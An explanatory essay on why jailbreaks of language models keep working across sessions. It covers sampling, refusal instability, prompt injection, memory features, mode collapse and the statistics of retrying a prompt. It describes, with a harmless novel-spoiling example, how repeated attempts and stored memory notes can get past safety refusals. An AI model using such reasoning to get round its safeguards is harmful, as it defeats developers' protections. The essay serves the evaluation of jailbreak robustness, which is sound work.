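# Why a single jailbreak of a language model can generalise across sessions

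## What a jailbreak is and what changes between sessions

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to produce output that its safeguards exist to prevent. Developers train language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware, and users look for ways around that training. A jailbreak that works in one conversation often works in the next. It may also work for other people, on other requests, or on another company's model. Part of the reason is that little changes from one conversation to the next.

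A company might build a chat assistant for readers of detective novels and train it never to reveal an ending. A reader, Marta, asks who the murderer is, and the assistant declines. She asks again in a roundabout way, and it names the butler. A spoiled novel harms nobody, but the case has the same parts as a serious one, including the question of what happens when Marta opens a new conversation tomorrow and asks in the same way.

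### How a model produces a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude's tokens average about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. How a model processes tokens depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes a language model as a function from a sequence of input tokens to a probability distribution over sequences of output tokens. In practice, the model generates one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software draws a stop token.

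The random draw is what engineers call sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous it is. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides each score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. With z_i for the score of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model can begin its reply to Marta's plain question with only two tokens. One begins a refusal and has a score of 2, and the other begins an answer and has a score of 0. At temperature 1, the refusal token has a probability of about 88%. That rises to about 98% at temperature 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. At temperature 2, it falls to about 73%.

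Even at temperature 0, a model can respond differently to the same prompt. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent a large open model the same harmless question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and the order depends on how many users' requests the server is handling in one batch. When the researchers used arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. Rounding differences this small can change which token the model picks only when two tokens score nearly the same, so they matter much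 less than sampling does at ordinary temperatures.

### Safety training and refusal

After pre-training, a model can predict the next token of any text but is not much of an assistant. Further training, called post-training, makes it one. As the US standards agency NIST (2025) outlines the process, developers first fine-tune the model on examples of how an assistant should respond. They then collect human comparisons between responses, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward for further training. Safety training is the part of post-training that covers harmful requests. It aims to produce refusals, responses in which the model declines the request, ideally with a polite explanation.

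All of this works by shifting probabilities. Marta's assistant declines her plain question because post-training made a refusal the likely response, but the model can still produce a less likely one. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often responses to the same request differ. He put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models (7 to 12 billion weights) twenty times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another AI model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. With the temperature held at 0, an average of 7.8% of requests got mixed labels, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

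Some of the change at temperature 0 came from inconsistent labelling. For one model, nine of the 81 requests with mixed labels had drawn identical responses. Instability also varied widely by topic. On the model that Larsen studied most closely, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Chance seems to matter most where post-training left the model near the line between refusing and answering. The requests were undisguised, and larger models may be steadier. Still, a refusal in one session does not guarantee that the model will refuse the same request in another.

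### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and fine-tuning

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", which seems to include failed attempts. In a draft scheme for grading the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic describes them as unusual ways of prompting that bypass a model's safeguards and so unblock the behaviour the safeguards prevent. This is closer to ordinary usage, which counts only successful attempts as jailbreaks.

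People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as the software developer Willison (2024) complained on his blog. Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine text from an untrusted source with instructions from someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. The model receives both in one stream. If Marta's assistant looked up a web page of book reviews where the page's owner had hidden an instruction to recommend a particular shop, that would be indirect prompt injection, with Marta as the victim, whereas in a jailbreak she is the attacker. The categories overlap, since an attacker can inject a jailbreak, and NIST classes a main user's overriding of the designer's instructions as direct prompt injection.

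Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Someone who can download a model's weights, or use a service for training it further, can train it to stop refusing, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. The altered copy then complies in every session because its weights are different. Jailbreaks are harder to explain because they keep working across sessions even though the model's weights are unchanged.

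### What a new session resets

A session is one conversation with a model, and it starts without the text of earlier conversations unless a memory feature supplies it. Even within a session, the model retains nothing between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, calls the interface stateless, meaning that the application sends the whole conversation with each new message. A newer option, still in beta, lets the server hold the conversation so the application doesn't have to resend it, but the server discards the text within an hour of last use and doesn't carry it into other conversations.

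A new session clears the conversation but doesn't change the weights, the system prompt or any guardrails. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the application's designer places before the user's input. Guardrails are safeguards outside the model's own training, such as filters on inputs and outputs. A librarian whom Marta had tricked into spoiling a novel would be on guard the next day, but her assistant doesn't remember the trick. It receives the same words in the same condition as before, so a different result would need explaining.

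Sampling is the main reason responses vary between sessions. Users of some recent models cannot turn it off. According to Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Rounding differences add a little more variation.

Updates can also change the system between sessions. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list four new models in seven weeks: Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, Haiku 5.5 on October 7 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. A program that requests an older model by name should keep getting it until Anthropic retires it, but the safeguards around a model can change under the same name. Anthropic warns that it might change the safety classifiers on Fable 5, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, in response to feedback. According to Anthropic's *What's new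 in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model runs a biology classifier alongside the cybersecurity one, and an application can automatically retry a declined request on a different model. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore reach two different systems without noticing.

As long as nobody updates anything, each fresh session is a new draw from the same distribution. A prompt's per-session success probability, p, is the chance that it gets past the safeguards in one such session. The chance of at least one success in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If Marta's wording works three times in ten, five sessions give her an 83% chance of learning the ending at least once. This only requires that a fair share of the assistant's possible responses name the murderer. The responses can vary in wording, so she doesn't need the repetition that might come from mode collapse, the concentration of a model's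 output on a few typical responses.

### Four meanings of "generalise"

People who say that a jailbreak generalises may mean that the same prompt works again in a fresh session. For example, Marta pastes in yesterday's wording and gets the butler again. The model and the request are unchanged, and p fully describes the situation.

They may also mean that the technique works on other requests. Marta tests this by swapping in the title of another novel, then trying the twist of a film. NIST calls an attack universal when it works across a range of separate queries, and Anthropic's severity scheme similarly measures breadth, the number of distinct tasks a technique works on. A high p for one novel doesn't show that the technique works on other requests, since the wording might exploit something peculiar to that book.

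Generalising can also mean that a jailbreak works on other models. If Marta's wording works on a rival company's assistant, which has different weights and safety training, the jailbreak has transferred. Angell and colleagues call a jailbreak transferable when success on the model it was made for implies success on the other one. NIST treats universality and transfer as separate properties, and an attack can have either without the other.

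Last, the jailbreak may work for other people. Suppose Marta posts her method on a forum and strangers start using it to spoil novels. A copied prompt gives the model the same input whoever types it, so it should work about as well for a stranger as for Marta, provided the stranger reaches the same system. A method that takes skill to apply may not transfer as easily. Two axes of Anthropic's scheme cover this. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero. Ease of weaponization is how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A public jailbreak could still be useless to nearly everyone who reads it if applying it takes too much skill.

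### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which it works. The rate means little unless you know how many attempts the testers allowed per request and who or what judged the responses.

Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 models whose weights anyone can download. A judging model scored every response from 0, for safe or irrelevant, to 1, for fully helpful with the harmful request. The researchers call the mean of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength and the maximum its success. A prompt that draws nine refusals and one fully helpful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. The mean is a better guide to what one user will see in one session, while the maximum better reflects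 what an attacker can get by trying repeatedly.

Testing each request once is cheap and common, but it can mislead on borderline requests. For one of Larsen's models, a single response matched the majority verdict of all twenty on 92.5% of requests. Among requests where a model complied at least once in twenty tries, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two. That figure excludes requests where the model never complied.

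Judges also differ in what they count as success. Some testers only search responses for stock refusal phrases, so they would count Marta's attempt as a success even if the assistant named a character from the wrong book. Stricter judges check whether the response contains what the user wanted. Even two capable AI judges given the same instructions can disagree. Larsen found that, on the same responses from the same model, the label changed for 32% of requests under one judge and 27% under the other.

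An attack success rate blends two of the meanings of "generalise", working across different requests and working repeatedly on the same request. Suppose a jailbreak scores 50% with one attempt per request. It might work every time on half of the requests and never on the rest, or it might work half the time on every request. If each request gets ten independent attempts and any success counts, the score stays at 50% in the first case but rises to 99.9% in the second. A developer would want to know which case it was facing, but couldn't tell from the single-attempt score.

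### When a service remembers

Memory features carry text from one session into another. Some services let users save standing preferences, and Anthropic's release notes mention a field for this in Claude's app called "Instructions for Claude". Other services have the assistant write notes about the user and add them to later conversations.

Suppose that Marta's wording works once, and that during the same session the service saves a note saying that this reader likes to know endings in advance. The next day she asks her plain question, without the roundabout wording, and the assistant tells her the ending. The model is responding to a new prompt, to which the service has added the saved note. Her original prompt has not succeeded a second time, because she did not send it again, although to her it looks as if the jailbreak has generalised to a new session.

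This is persistence, and it is much weaker evidence than it appears. If the assistant spoils thirty novels over the following month, the thirty successes are not independent, because they all depend on the same stored sentence. Deleting the note would probably stop them. A stranger with an empty memory who types Marta's plain question gets the refusal that she first got. Sampling still applies in each session, so the note may fail on some days, but those sessions measure the reliability of the note together with the question, not of the original jailbreak. The distinction may hardly matter to the user, but it matters a good deal to whoever has to fix the problem, because clearing the stored note leaves the original wording as effective as before, and training the model against that wording may do nothing about the note. An easy check is to send the original prompt several times from a new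 account with memory switched off.

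## Mode collapse and how post-training narrows a model's outputs

Mode collapse is a common explanation for why jailbreaks keep working. On this account, a language model gives much the same output every time, so a prompt that got through yesterday will get through today. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and sameness counts as collapse only when other responses would be as good. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France has not collapsed, because no other answer is correct. A request to name a shade of blue has hundreds of good answers, but *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports about 18 different shades in 100 responses from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

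The mode collapse explanation has some merit because post-training tends to narrow what models produce, partly for mathematical reasons. But the studies that show this narrowing mostly measure variety in wording or ideas, whereas a jailbreak depends on whether the model complies.

### Measuring output diversity

Researchers measure output diversity by sampling many responses to one prompt and comparing them. They measure variety of wording by counting distinct words and short phrases. To compare meaning, they use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Averaging this over all pairs gives one figure for the batch. The Vendi Score converts the pairwise similarities into an effective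 number of different responses, so 16 identical responses score 1 and 16 unrelated ones score 16. A classifier can also judge whether pairs of responses contradict each other, which detects differences in what they assert.

When a prompt has only a few possible answers, their probabilities are enough to measure how varied the model's outputs are. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The collision probability, Σ p², is the chance that two independent responses are the same. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the collision probability is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Its inverse, about 1.9, is the effective number of answers. With a 99% to 1% split, the effective number falls to 1.02.

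### From image generators to chat assistants

Researchers first used the term "mode collapse" for generative adversarial networks, image generators trained against a second network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. These generators could end up producing only a few convincing pictures and lose most of the variety in their training data.

Janus (2022), a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, carried the term over to language models in a forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post compared davinci, an OpenAI model with only pre-training, to text-davinci-002, a version further trained to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer to the question, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly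 favoured 97, whereas davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

Raising the temperature didn't help. At 1.4 the bug response barely changed, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent. A higher temperature flattens the whole distribution at every token, so nonsense becomes likely about as soon as the sensible alternatives do.

The post's original title wrongly attributed mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of post-training that uses predicted human preferences as a reward. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. A commenter pointed to OpenAI's description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that human labellers had given the top mark. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially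 cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The bias towards 97 was gone, and the base model's outputs were not consistently more varied across several prompts.

That didn't settle the matter either. One commenter under the follow-up found text-davinci-003 much narrower in practice, especially at poetry, and suspected the measurement was at fault. The follow-up had measured the entropy of the next token. A model's word choices could vary throughout each story while every story still ended with a wedding party, an example that had already come up with another RLHF model. The dispute was partly about whether to look for sameness in individual word choices or in whole outputs.

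### What reward training aims for

There is a theoretical reason to expect narrowing from RLHF, whatever happened with those two models. Suppose training did nothing except maximise the average reward. The best policy would then be to give the highest-scoring response every time, an outcome that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* describes as distribution collapse. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With x for the prompt, y for a response, π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, it is

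KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref makes unlikely. With r(x,y) for the reward, training then looks for the π that maximises

Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets how much a given departure costs. Probabilities have to add up to 1, which brings in a constant λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

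r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β − λ = 0

and solving for π(y|x) gives the optimum,

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β)

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The sign ∝ means that these products must still be divided by their sum over all responses.

Suppose a reader asks Marta's assistant to recommend a first detective novel, and the reference model suggests title A 60% of the time and title B 40%. The reward for A is higher by 1. With β = 1, A's weight becomes 0.6 × e ≈ 1.63 against 0.4 for B, so A rises to about 80%. With β = 0.1, A's initial weight is instead multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000, and A rises to over 99.99%. The initial lead hardly matters when β is this small, because B would also end up above 99.99% if it had the higher reward.

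GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) work out the consequences of the formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Training multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes one response more than 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally probable before training. If two responses have the same reward, their ratio doesn't change, however weak the penalty, so A and B would stay at 60 to 40. Perfect training on this objective therefore produces a narrow model whenever rewards differ slightly and β is small, and it never makes a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

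Rewards learned from human preferences often differ only slightly between responses. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer one response to another, the standard method of fitting rewards to comparisons gives a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the trained model produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time, or odds of about a million to one.

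Slocum and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the KL penalty, even though a heavier penalty always pulls the model back towards the more varied reference model. The KL term can be split into a part that rewards spreading probability over more outputs and a part that rewards staying close to the reference model, and they object that a single coefficient, β, sets the weight of both. When they weighted the parts separately in fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, they got more varied responses with less damage to quality than from raising the temperature. So the penalty does help preserve variety, but it is too weak at the usual settings, and strengthening it means giving up some of the reward.

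The KL penalty guarantees that the optimal model gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce, as a proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows. In the example with β = 0.1, the assistant would still recommend B about once in 33,000 sessions. The same is true of refusals, so reward training can make an answer to a dangerous request extremely rare, but at the optimum it can't remove the answer altogether.

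### Other proposed causes

The formula preserves a 60/40 split between two responses that deserve the same reward. In practice the reward may favour the more conventional one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters gave higher marks for overall helpfulness to text to which a base model (one with only pre-training) assigned a higher probability. The paper models the reward as true quality plus α · log π_ref(y|x) and estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Substituting this reward into the optimum raises π_ref to the power γ = 1 + α/β. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and a 60/40 split between equally good answers becomes 69/31. If α is five times β, the split becomes 92/8.

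Answers marked equally correct can differ in quality, so some of the effect may come from raters rewarding clarity. The direction of the bias still seems well supported, and it would explain why models converge on the most stereotyped answer in particular.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the problem in the objective of maximising average reward. A model learns from its own samples, so a response that comes up more often also gets more reinforcement. In their idealised version of training, the log-ratio of two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

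p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is the current probability of an outcome and a is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and the rest goes to bad answers. Both good answers have the same a, but the first gets a push half as large again, so it pulls further ahead. On a small grid with four equally good goals, standard training put most of the probability on one of them, and a version that divided each reward by how often the outcome occurred covered all four.

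This is compatible with the finding that equal rewards leave ratios unchanged, because that finding depends on a KL penalty. The penalty gives training a fixed target in which equally rewarded responses keep their original proportions. Without it, small leads grow. How well either account describes a particular model depends on the strength of the penalty and how long training lasts, since real training stops well short of any theoretical end point.

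Neither account covers supervised fine-tuning on example responses, which uses no reward. If the data contain one response per prompt, a model that fits the data perfectly gives that response a probability of 1. If all the examples come from one or two sources, the model also learns the habits of those sources.

### How much diversity post-training removes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose intermediate versions are all public, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested opinions. Each version had 7 billion weights and gave 16 responses to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

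The versions belong to three lines that start from the same base model. Think was first trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, and Instruct on a broader mix of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the model to pairs of better and worse responses and has the same theoretical optimum as RLHF. Their final stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, in percentage points averaged over the tasks.

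| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Post-training removed about two thirds of the diversity in the two full model lines. Sixteen responses from the base model were effectively equivalent to about 3.4 different ones, while 16 from the finished Think and Instruct models were equivalent to about 1.8.

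Imitation caused most of the loss of diversity and reinforcement learning caused the least, even though the final stage of Think and Instruct had no KL penalty. This suggests that reward training alone isn't to blame. Reinforcement learning may have had less effect because every correct answer earned the same reward, which left no small differences in reward for training to amplify. These results are averages, and there were exceptions. On a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Think and Instruct are also hard to compare, because Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned version and regained some of the diversity that version had lost.

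Post-training reduced mistakes, so some of the lost variety was in wrong answers and wasn't worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, 83% of the drop remained on an instruction-following test but just 38% on one of the programming tests.

In story writing, Think's score for variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over post-training, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader comparing two of its stories line by line might therefore think the model had become more inventive.

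### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models also give similar responses. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, picked 100, and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models at a temperature of 1. A model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of model-request combinations. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a social media page.

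For comparison, Jiang and colleagues note that random pairs of responses from the whole pool have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. But such pairs usually answer different requests, so they would differ however inventive the models were. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead measured pairs of responses that express different ideas but answer the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8, so part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but nobody has measured how similar 50 people's answers would be.

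The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and described two clusters of responses, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and sorted 750 responses by what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets, and were followed by a long tail of rarer images. Rivers were still by far the most common image, but the results mean that alternatives were present at low probability and a change of prompt could bring them out.

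Zhang and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. Asking a model for several responses and the probability of each raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Post-training seems to leave much of the variety in the model but make it unlikely to appear under the usual prompt.

### Models that vary too much

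*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that a fine-tuned model can be either less or more varied than the people it is meant to imitate, so fine-tuning alone does not predict the direction of the error. Its measure is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as the people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than they are.

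Three of four small post-trained models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on opinion surveys, which is mode collapse. On programming problems, the four models' ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some wrote more varied programs than human programmers did. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. In an experiment with artificial languages, where the right probabilities were known exactly, training on limited data produced errors in both directions. The gap between the two collision probabilities provably can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a model that has learned its target well can't be far off in diversity.

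Collapse therefore depends on what the training data contain and how well the model has learned them, and fine-tuning need not cause it. The right amount of diversity also depends on the request. A sensible target for opinions is the spread of opinions in a population, but when the developer wants a request refused, the target is a refusal every time, and a model that complies once in twenty attempts is too diverse.

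### Diversity of wording and diversity of decision

Marta's assistant could decline to name the murderer in a hundred different ways, such as by apologising, teasing her, or praising the author's plotting. Its replies would score as varied on any measure of wording, although it made the same decision every time. Replies with similar wording can also reflect different decisions. "The murderer in this novel is the butler" and "The murderer in this novel is a secret" share most of their words, and might well score as similar under an embedding model, but only the first reveals the murderer.

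Entropy makes the difference in scale clear. If every response counts as either compliance or refusal, then

H(response) = H(decision) + H(response given decision)

The first term on the right cannot exceed one bit, because there are only two decisions, but the second can be much larger. Suppose that Marta's roundabout wording works three times in ten, and that the assistant has 1,000 equally likely phrasings for either decision. The decision contributes about 0.9 bits and the phrasing about 10. If post-training cut the phrasings to two, total entropy would fall from 10.8 bits to 1.9, but her wording would still work three times in ten. If post-training instead left the phrasings alone and stopped the assistant from naming the butler, the total would fall only to 10.0. A study of output diversity would detect the large drop in the first case but might miss the small one in the second, even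 though only the second change stops the jailbreak.

Most of the studies above measure wording or ideas, not this decision. Karouzos and colleagues come closer by testing whether responses contradict each other. On contested topics, Think's responses had become alike in overall meaning, yet pairs of them still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. The researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected several viewpoints or incoherence. Instruct had narrowed on both measures. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse pattern, as their prompting method made responses more varied without making the models less safe.

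The closest match is *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), in which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer fine-tuned models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, and recorded which of two actions each model chose. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon picked the trained side on nearly all new questions. So a model's decisions can collapse to one side, even on topics outside the training data. But the study distinguishes a model's default, meaning what it chooses when the prompt takes no side, from its ability to follow a prompt that asks for the other side. A model can have a one-sided default and still switch when told to. In the experiments, the ability to switch started out high but declined with more training.

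The same separation applies to refusals, although refusing a harmful request is different from choosing between values. A 99.99% refusal rate on one prompt describes only that prompt. In the formula for the optimum, both the reference probabilities and the rewards depend on the prompt x, which a jailbreak changes. The same sharpening then applies to whichever decision is ahead under the new prompt. If that is compliance, the model will comply almost every time, and if it is still refusal, the jailbreak will almost never work. Mode collapse could therefore make a successful jailbreak more repeatable, but only if the choice between complying and refusing has narrowed under that prompt. Testing this requires repeating the prompt and counting the refusals.

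## How reliably a successful jailbreak works a second time

If mode collapse is the reason jailbreaks keep working, the reasoning has to go roughly like this:

1. The system that receives the prompt is the same in every session.
2. Post-training has concentrated the model's output on a few typical responses.
3. The model's decision to comply with a given prompt or refuse it is therefore nearly fixed.
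4. A prompt that worked once will therefore work again.

Each step has some support, but the last is the weakest, because a model that makes nearly the same decision every time may nearly always refuse, in which case the one success was luck.

Testing the whole argument would require measuring, across several models, how varied each model's outputs are and how often successful jailbreaks work on it again. No published study appears to do both, so the link from low output diversity to jailbreak reuse is an inference from studies of the separate steps.

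### Same system, different text

Between updates, a new session changes neither the weights nor the system prompt, so the system stays the same unless its developer deliberately randomises the defences. An unchanged system can still produce different text, even at temperature 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at this setting. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A jailbreak can still succeed when the wording of the response changes, as long as the model complies again.

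The claim that post-training narrows a model's output also holds up, at least for open-ended requests like the one for shades of blue in *Forty Shades of Blue*. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that developers can easily miss this, because each response may score well on its own even as the range of responses shrinks.

### Is the decision nearly fixed?

Models usually respond consistently to plain harmful requests. In Larsen's tests, all twenty responses to a request got the same label in 72% to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

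The other 18% to 28% seem less unstable than those figures suggest, because a response could change between refusal and partial answer without the model ever complying in full. Counting partial answers as compliance lowered the average share of requests with a changed decision from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. Models complied fully at least once in only 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs, or about 13%. Those pairs were fairly easy to exploit, though, since the expected number of attempts before the first compliance was five or fewer in 69% of them.

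These results are weak support for reuse because the stable decisions were mostly refusals, and Larsen tested no jailbreak prompts. Within each model, the requests that drew more compliance also drew less consistent decisions. This is partly because a request that the model always refuses has a perfect stability score, so the first few compliances can only lower it. But the pattern leaves open the possibility that a jailbreak stops a model from refusing reliably without making it comply reliably.

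In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) collected 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from 150 small models and calculated how often each prompt avoided a refusal. Pairs of models that shared a pre-training run and differed only in the order of their post-training examples had nearly the same rate for each prompt. After a correction for sampling noise, the correlation between their rates averaged 0.984, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

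So a prompt's per-session success probability, p, seems to be a lasting property of that prompt on that model, but p need not be close to 0 or 1. If Marta's roundabout wording works three times in ten, it can keep that rate across many sessions and still fail tomorrow. The high correlation shows that some prompts consistently do better than others, which is weaker than what the argument needs. Chang and colleagues also counted any coherent response that wasn't a refusal as a success, so some successes may have been useless to an attacker.

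### The chance of a second success

Suppose someone has a large collection of jailbreak prompts and tries each of them once. Every prompt has its own p, which stays the same from session to session, and the sessions are independent. A prompt picked at random succeeds on its first try with probability E[p], the average of p over the collection. It succeeds in two sessions out of two with probability E[p²]. The chance of a second success after a first is therefore

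E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

where Var(p) is the variance of p across the collection. The right-hand side follows from the identity E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p).

The extra term, Var(p) / E[p], is how much a first success raises the expected chance of a second. If every prompt has the same p, the variance is zero and a first success doesn't change the expected chance. If the prompts differ, a success makes it more likely that this prompt is one of the better ones, so the next attempt has a better chance than the first did.

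The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how p varies, because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and takes many shapes. It has two parameters, α and β, and gives each value of p a density proportional to p^(α−1) · (1−p)^(β−1). Its mean is α / (α+β), and the chance of a second success after a first works out as

(α + 1) / (α + β + 1)

When both parameters are below 1, as in Beta(0.1, 0.9), most prompts have a p near 0 or near 1, as they would if decisions were nearly fixed. Beta(1, 9) has the same mean, 0.1, but most of its prompts have a low, non-negligible p.

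Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give an exact formula for the chance of at least one success in N attempts:

1 − Γ(α+β) · Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) · Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Monteuuis and colleagues give the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is E[p^k]. The table shows the results for the two Beta distributions and the two extreme cases. All four collections have an average p of 0.1.

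| How p varies across the prompts | Second success after a first | At least one success in ten sessions | Ten successes in ten sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt in ten always works, the others never | 100% | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 55% | 26% | 1 in 76 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 18% | 53% | 1 in 92,000 |
| Every prompt works one time in ten | 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |

For a given average success rate, the more consistently a model responds to the same prompt, the more likely a successful jailbreak is to work again and the less likely a failed one is to work on a retry. Mode collapse would have both effects if it made a model's decisions more consistent without changing how often it complied overall. A tester who tries every prompt once would miss this difference and report an attack success rate of 10% for all four collections.

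Results from more sessions refine the estimate of p. If a prompt from a Beta(α, β) collection succeeds in k of n sessions, its p follows Beta(α+k, β+n−k). Under Beta(0.1, 0.9), a prompt that has worked twice in a row has a 70% chance of working next time, and one that has worked three times in a row has a 78% chance. Under Beta(1, 9), the chances are only 25% and 31%. A failure in the first session lowers the chance of success from 10% to 5% under Beta(0.1, 0.9), but only to 9% under Beta(1, 9).

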